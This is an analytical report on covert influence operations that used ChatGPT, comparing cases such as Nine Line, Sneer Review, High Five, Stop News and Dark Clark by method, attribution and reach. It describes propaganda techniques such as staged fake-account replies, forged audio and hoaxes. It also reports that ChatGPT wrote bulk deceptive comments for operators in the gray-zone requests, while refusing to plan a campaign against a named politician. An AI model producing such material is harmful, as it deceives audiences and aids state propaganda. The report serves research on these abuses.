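These denials are too general to test because they do not dispute any particular account, post or document. Liu's claim that the government opposes fake accounts is hard to reconcile with the evidence about InfinitUs. Still, a routine denial is not a sign of guilt, and an embassy spokesperson might not know about a contract that a provincial office had signed.

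### After the bans

OpenAI closed the operators' ChatGPT accounts but had no control over their X accounts. OpenAI wrote that the accounts Philstar.com had found "had continued to operate" after the bans. This suggests that the bans came before Philstar.com's article of 25 August 2025. If OpenAI was referring to the posts in Thinkfi's collection, the bans came before the end of June.

The operators could keep going without ChatGPT by pasting old scripts again, and Philstar.com's data suggest that they often did. They could also have switched to another model. OpenAI's October report describes Chinese-speaking hackers who used ChatGPT while researching what they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. It is not known whether Nine—emdash Line's operators did anything similar.

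By the time of the report, X had suspended many of the accounts that posted the ChatGPT text. OpenAI does not say how many, or whether X acted on its information. PressOne.ph's experience suggests that suspensions achieve little. X had permanently suspended 24 of the Chinese-named accounts in that network by January 2025, yet PressOne.ph's count rose from nearly 100 accounts to 223 by mid-April. Some of the increase may be older accounts that it found later. But the suspended accounts had each posted only three items, all within the same hour, so their owners lost little.

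### The "Tech and Tariffs" campaign

Marcos appeared again in June 2026, in an operation on a different subject. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who produced short comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. They asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but left out China and its leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI rated the campaign Category One, the lowest on the scale.

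One of the X accounts that posted a Trump cartoon had also posted images of Marcos that accounts from Nine—emdash Line had shared earlier. As an example, OpenAI shows a cartoon with an inset picture of Marcos taking drugs, next to the drug video from the older operation. The company called this overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection", but thought it strengthened the impression of "a nexus of activity on X" serving Chinese influence efforts.

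This is a fair reading. The picture alone proves little, because the video had been public for almost two years. An account that combines it with complaints about American tariffs is more informative, since few ordinary users would care about both. The account's owner probably worked for Chinese interests, but may have taken the picture from a shared pool of material without contact with the earlier team.

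OpenAI published much more evidence about who ran "Tech and Tariffs". The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a connection's origin. They asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai, in terms typical of China's public security system. One user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a Chinese expression for accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI still could not establish which institution the users belonged to. The link between the two operations is too weak for this evidence to show who ran Nine—emdash Line.

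OpenAI also had a stake in its investigation, because accounts that amplified the campaign were spreading false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

### Later campaigns against Marcos

Two other research groups found Chinese-linked accounts attacking Marcos in 2026. FDD's *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026) describes more than 330 accounts active from December 2025 to February 2026 on X, Tumblr, Blogspot, Quora and YouTube. FDD sorted them into six clusters, one of which promoted protest hashtags in the Philippines and portrayed Marcos as illegitimate. The largest cluster, with 151 accounts, blamed Trump for worsening the fentanyl crisis, and another denied human rights abuses in Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang.

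FDD published stronger evidence of a Chinese origin for the accounts it studied than OpenAI did for Nine—emdash Line. X's location labels placed several of the accounts in Hong Kong or showed that they had connected through the Chinese version of its Android app, although many claimed to belong to citizens of the countries they wrote about. The accounts covered some of the same subjects as Nine—emdash Line, but FDD does not mention that operation or link any account to it.

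In June 2026 DFRLab reported on 50 Facebook profiles that it attributed to Spamouflage. They filled the comment sections of Filipino activists, including a leftist student group and the country's largest left-wing labor federation, with posts about corruption, Marcos's supposed drug use and his rivalry with Sara Duterte. Many of the activists' posts at the time were about two students whom the army had killed in April, but the profiles' comments mostly didn't address the killings. One profile wrote, "Little Marcos, die quickly, Support Sara to become president." The network had also taken over a Facebook group and renamed it "Philippines fact sharing", but the protest video it posted there drew no reaction from real users.

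DFRLab connected these profiles to FDD's accounts on X through shared hashtags and AI-generated images. It offered no new evidence that Nine—emdash Line was part of Spamouflage, although it mentioned the Philstar.com investigation and OpenAI's findings in a passage on that network's history, which could give that impression. OpenAI did not trace any of the operation's posts to Facebook, where these 50 profiles were active.

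Some of the profiles posted about drug use in the United States or advertised visa-free travel to China before they turned to Philippine protests, so their operators evidently move accounts between subjects. If the people behind Nine—emdash Line did the same with the accounts that X missed, a search for posts about Marcos or Vietnam would no longer find them.

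## How it compares with other operations in OpenAI's reports

Nine—emdash Line was a typical failure among the influence operations in OpenAI's threat reports. Few of these operations are rated above Category Two on the six-category Breakout Scale, as Johnson noted in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026). The operators of the higher-rated campaigns did things that the people behind Nine—emdash Line apparently never tried.

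### The series from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI published its first threat report, on government-affiliated groups, in February 2024. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), its first report on such operations, followed in May. The company had found "no significant audience increase" due to its services. According to KQED, Ben Nimmo said at the time that AI helped operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

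Broader reports, which covered scams or hacking as well as influence operations, followed in October 2024, in February, June and October 2025, and in February 2026. OpenAI then turned to narrower subjects. In June 2026 it reported on Chinese operators who had joined American arguments about AI, including those behind the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covered accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covered one Russian and one Iranian operation. By then the company had exposed 30 covert influence operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

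### Sneer Review

Four months before it reported on Nine—emdash Line, OpenAI described a Chinese campaign that worked in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025), the operators prompted mostly in Chinese and had ChatGPT write short comments in English, Chinese and occasionally Urdu. Many appeared on TikTok and X. A main account, often created for a single post, published something, and the operation's other accounts replied. In one TikTok example, ChatGPT had written the channel's name, the video's subtitles and every visible comment.

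The operators wrote dozens of hostile comments about *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party, and then a long article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash. They also posted a video falsely claiming that Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist critical of Chinese investment, had appeared in a pornographic film, and added hundreds of comments.

When the United States closed USAID, its foreign aid agency, another China-linked operation wrote comments both for and against the decision. Since both operations took opposing sides of an argument within a few months, staged disagreement may be a common technique, and the reply praising Jimmy Lai in the Nine—emdash Line case looks less like a blunder.

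The operators also used ChatGPT to draft internal documents, including a performance review that described how they had set up and run the operation. Operators who write performance reviews have to satisfy a supervisor, who can count posts more easily than measure whether they changed anyone's mind. This may be why operators keep posting when their audience is made up of their own accounts. One user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI could not verify this.

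Two of the operation's TikTok videos drew 25,000 likes between them, and posts by its main X account typically had around 10,000 views each. Its two Facebook pages had no followers. OpenAI suspected that the operators had faked some of the likes and views, as they had faked many of the comments. It therefore rated the operation at the low end of Category Three if the figures were authentic, and lower if more evidence of faking emerged. Readers can dispute this rating because the figures behind it are available to them.

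### High Five

The June 2025 report also covered a campaign from the opposite side of Philippine politics. OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) connected it to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. The operators gave ChatGPT social media posts about political events and asked it to suggest themes for replies. They then had it write many comments on each theme, usually ten words or fewer, in English and Taglish (a mix of Tagalog and English). Most comments praised President Marcos or criticized Vice President Sara Duterte. Some called her "Princess Fiona", possibly after the *Shrek* character.

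Five TikTok channels began posting in mid-February 2025. They carried the same videos with different captions, and dozens of other accounts commented on them. On Facebook, the operators commented under news reports from mainstream outlets, where real readers might see them. They posted thousands of comments in all, but OpenAI found none with more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most had none. OpenAI put both this operation and Nine—emdash Line in Category Two.

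This result makes it less likely that Nine—emdash Line failed because its operators were foreign. A Philippine company that wrote in the local mix of languages and used local nicknames did no better with the same method.

The two cases differ much more in attribution. The users behind High Five had ChatGPT write ordinary marketing material and sales pitches that described the operation. OpenAI could name a company but did not name the client. After the bans, the operators apparently tried several times to return to ChatGPT.

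### Stop News

The Russian operators of Stop News, another operation in the October 2025 report, used AI far more elaborately than Nine—emdash Line did. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how they used ChatGPT to write French articles praising Russia's role in Africa, English articles criticizing Ukraine, and scripts and prompts for other companies' video tools. Some of their videos featured an AI-generated newsreader. The operators apparently worked for a marketing company, which also used ChatGPT to write advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. OpenAI had first exposed them a year earlier.

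The effort achieved little. The newsreader's YouTube and TikTok channels had about 1,900 followers each, and views of the TikTok videos ranged from 87 to 63,300. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had shared the YouTube videos or that the media had cited them. One caption contained a French spelling mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, apparently because somebody had transcribed the caption from the audio and nobody who knew French had checked it.

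In October 2024, OpenAI placed Stop News in Category Three, largely because British websites seemed to have agreed to carry its material as "information partners". VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content without the site administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two.

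### "Cyber special operations"

In February 2026 OpenAI reported on a single ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user had asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and was soon to become Japan's prime minister. The plan included negative comments, complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents, and posts stirring up anger over American tariffs. The model refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

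ChatGPT had written comments in bulk for Nine—emdash Line's operators, probably because requests for comments fall into the gray zone, while a plan to discredit a named politician is easy to recognize.

The anti-Takaichi campaign still did badly. OpenAI found its hashtag, which translates as "right-wing symbiont", on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views.

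The user's status reports described a much larger effort, which the police called "cyber special operations". It involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on local computers. The user listed more than 100 tactics, some of which did not need a wide audience. Operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of Jie Lijian, a living dissident. They also claimed to have filed thousands of complaints against another critic, Hui Bo, to get X to restrict his account. OpenAI found that X had restricted it, but could not confirm why.

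The insults that Nine—emdash Line's accounts aimed at Hong Kong exiles could have done harm of this sort too, if the exiles saw them.

### Dark Clark

The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 differed most from Nine—emdash Line. Its operators prompted mainly in Russian and reached ChatGPT through VPNs. They mostly had it write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny. They did use it for some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

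The operators ran a front called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators used the name "Mia Clark" to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work. The center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. Its staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

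Several hoaxes reached the news or drew an official response:

- **Peru.** The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles detest. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.
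- **Ecuador.** Fake audio clips had the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. The fact-checkers at Lupa Media also reported on a TikTok video that falsely accused the government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine.
- **Bolivia.** During anti-government protests, the operators released a fake recording in which a water company employee said that the state was about to shut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial.

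OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the highest rating it had given any operation it had disrupted. Johnson connects the rating to the fact-checks and official denials. The Polish politician's reaction best fits Nimmo's test of amplification by prominent people. However, a government denial can also spread a rumor to people who had not heard it.

Category Five is a safer rating than Category Six. The operators told their superiors that some Peruvian schools had held the events and sent back photographs. If true, that would count as concrete action and support a Category Six rating, but the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

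OpenAI did not establish who employed the operators. They often asked about Politology, a successor to the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. They also claimed credit for stunts that others had linked to Politology, including a fabricated story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. This is weak evidence that they belonged to Politology, because they often boasted.

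| Operation | Who was behind it | What ChatGPT did | Where the content went | Reach OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine—emdash Line | Unidentified operators, apparently in China | Short comments in English and Cantonese, growth advice | X, Instagram, TikTok | Little or no engagement; Category Two |
| Sneer Review | Chinese-speaking users; one claimed to work for the Propaganda Department | Posts, comments, performance reviews | TikTok and X, some Reddit and Facebook | 25,000 likes on two videos, some possibly fake; low Category Three at most |
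| High Five | Comm&Sense Inc, a Philippine marketing company | Themes, short comments, sales pitches | TikTok, Facebook | Single-digit reactions at best; Category Two |
| Stop News | Apparently a Russian marketing company | Articles, video scripts, prompts for other video tools | Fake news sites, X, YouTube, TikTok | 172 followers on its main X account, about 255,000 YouTube views; Category Two, down from Three |
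| "Cyber special operations" | A user associated with Chinese law enforcement | Edited status reports; refused to plan the Takaichi campaign | X, Pixiv, Blogspot, YouTube, apparently without ChatGPT text | For the Takaichi campaign, single-digit views on YouTube and at most 108 on Pixiv |
| Dark Clark | Unidentified operators in Russia, possibly linked to Politology | Internal reports, some forged documents and audio scripts | News outlets, social media, a front research center | News stories, fact-checks and official denials; Category Five |

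### Why some campaigns traveled further

The quality of the writing explains little of the difference. The best evidence comes from "Fish Food", a Russian operation in the February 2026 report. One of its users had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while the one from an account with 827 followers got 57. Six tweets make a small sample, and their wording varied, but wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

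The team behind the Iranian operation in the October 2026 report, "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The same team also posted batches of social media comments. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two, according to Bot Mutiny.

According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI concluded that campaigns that placed stories in established media appeared to reach a wider audience than those that relied on fake accounts. This is probably right, but the ratings make the pattern look stronger than it is, because the scale defines Category Four as mainstream media coverage. OpenAI gave two other operations a low Category Four for articles on Argentine and African news sites, while Stop News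 stayed in Category Two with 255,000 YouTube views. Some of those articles may have had far fewer readers than that. Even the Iranian articles often attracted few comments or reactions, according to Johnson.

The evidence for Dark Clark is stronger because it does not depend on that definition. A government is unlikely to deny a rumor about the water supply unless officials think people have heard it. The hoaxes account for most of this documented success. The research center was more elaborate, but the Bolivian government did not have to deny its articles on India and Latin America.

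The operators of Nine—emdash Line had much less to work with. Most of the X accounts that Philstar.com found had no followers, and OpenAI reported no invented journalists or forged documents in the case. The Marcos video, their most newsworthy item, was old and had already been debunked.

ChatGPT gave the operators text, which was already the least expensive part of an influence operation. Established accounts, salaried researchers and a reputation with editors take money or time. AI may help more when an operator has to convince an editor. According to Bot Mutiny, Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian operators write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

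### How far to trust the series

OpenAI chooses which cases to publish from among the operators it has caught, who may not be the best ones. Linvill doubted that China would use OpenAI's chatbot if it were serious about influencing the American debate over data centers, according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*. The February 2026 case supports this doubt. A large police operation had its own Chinese models, and OpenAI learned of it because one user wanted help with paperwork. The many low ratings in the series are therefore weak evidence about operations that never use ChatGPT.

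Even a banned user's prompts give a partial and sometimes flattering account of an operation. The Dark Clark operators exaggerated their successes to their superiors, and OpenAI's investigators had to look for news stories and denials that would confirm the claimed successes.

Outside researchers have even less to work with. OpenAI's case studies contain screenshots and selected figures, but those on Nine—emdash Line, Sneer Review, High Five and Stop News do not include full lists of accounts that others could examine. More disclosure is possible, as Meta showed by publishing a spreadsheet of indicators from its 2023 investigation of Spamouflage. OpenAI linked to that spreadsheet in its February 2026 report. Publishing account names can expose innocent users included by mistake and tell operators what gave them away, but neither risk would prevent OpenAI from publishing totals.

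OpenAI also has political and commercial interests in the subject. In the October 2025 report, it presented its work against covert influence operations as part of building "democratic AI", shaped by "the democratic principles America has always stood for". Describing its product this way gives OpenAI a reason to publicize Chinese and Russian abuse. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI was raising money to build American data centers when it exposed Chinese posts against them, so it was not a neutral party. It also noted that OpenAI did not blame foreign propaganda for Americans' opposition to the data centers.

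OpenAI's choice of cases is less one-sided than its framing. High Five promoted the president of an American ally, and OpenAI named the company involved. The May 2024 report covered an Israeli operation as well as Russian and Chinese ones. These cases count against the idea that OpenAI exposes only US rivals, though it could still be biased in what it leaves out.

Outsiders have also confirmed parts of the reports. Philstar.com had found part of Nine—emdash Line's network before OpenAI named the operation. After OpenAI exposed the International Burke Institute, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, checked the institute's list of affiliated experts and found at least three of the Council's own current or former experts on it, none of whom had heard of the institute.

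The Stop News correction is good evidence that OpenAI will lower a rating when others prove it wrong. Researchers could disprove that rating because the supposed partner websites were public and they could examine how the articles had got there. They cannot test Nine—emdash Line's rating in the same way without a full list of its accounts.
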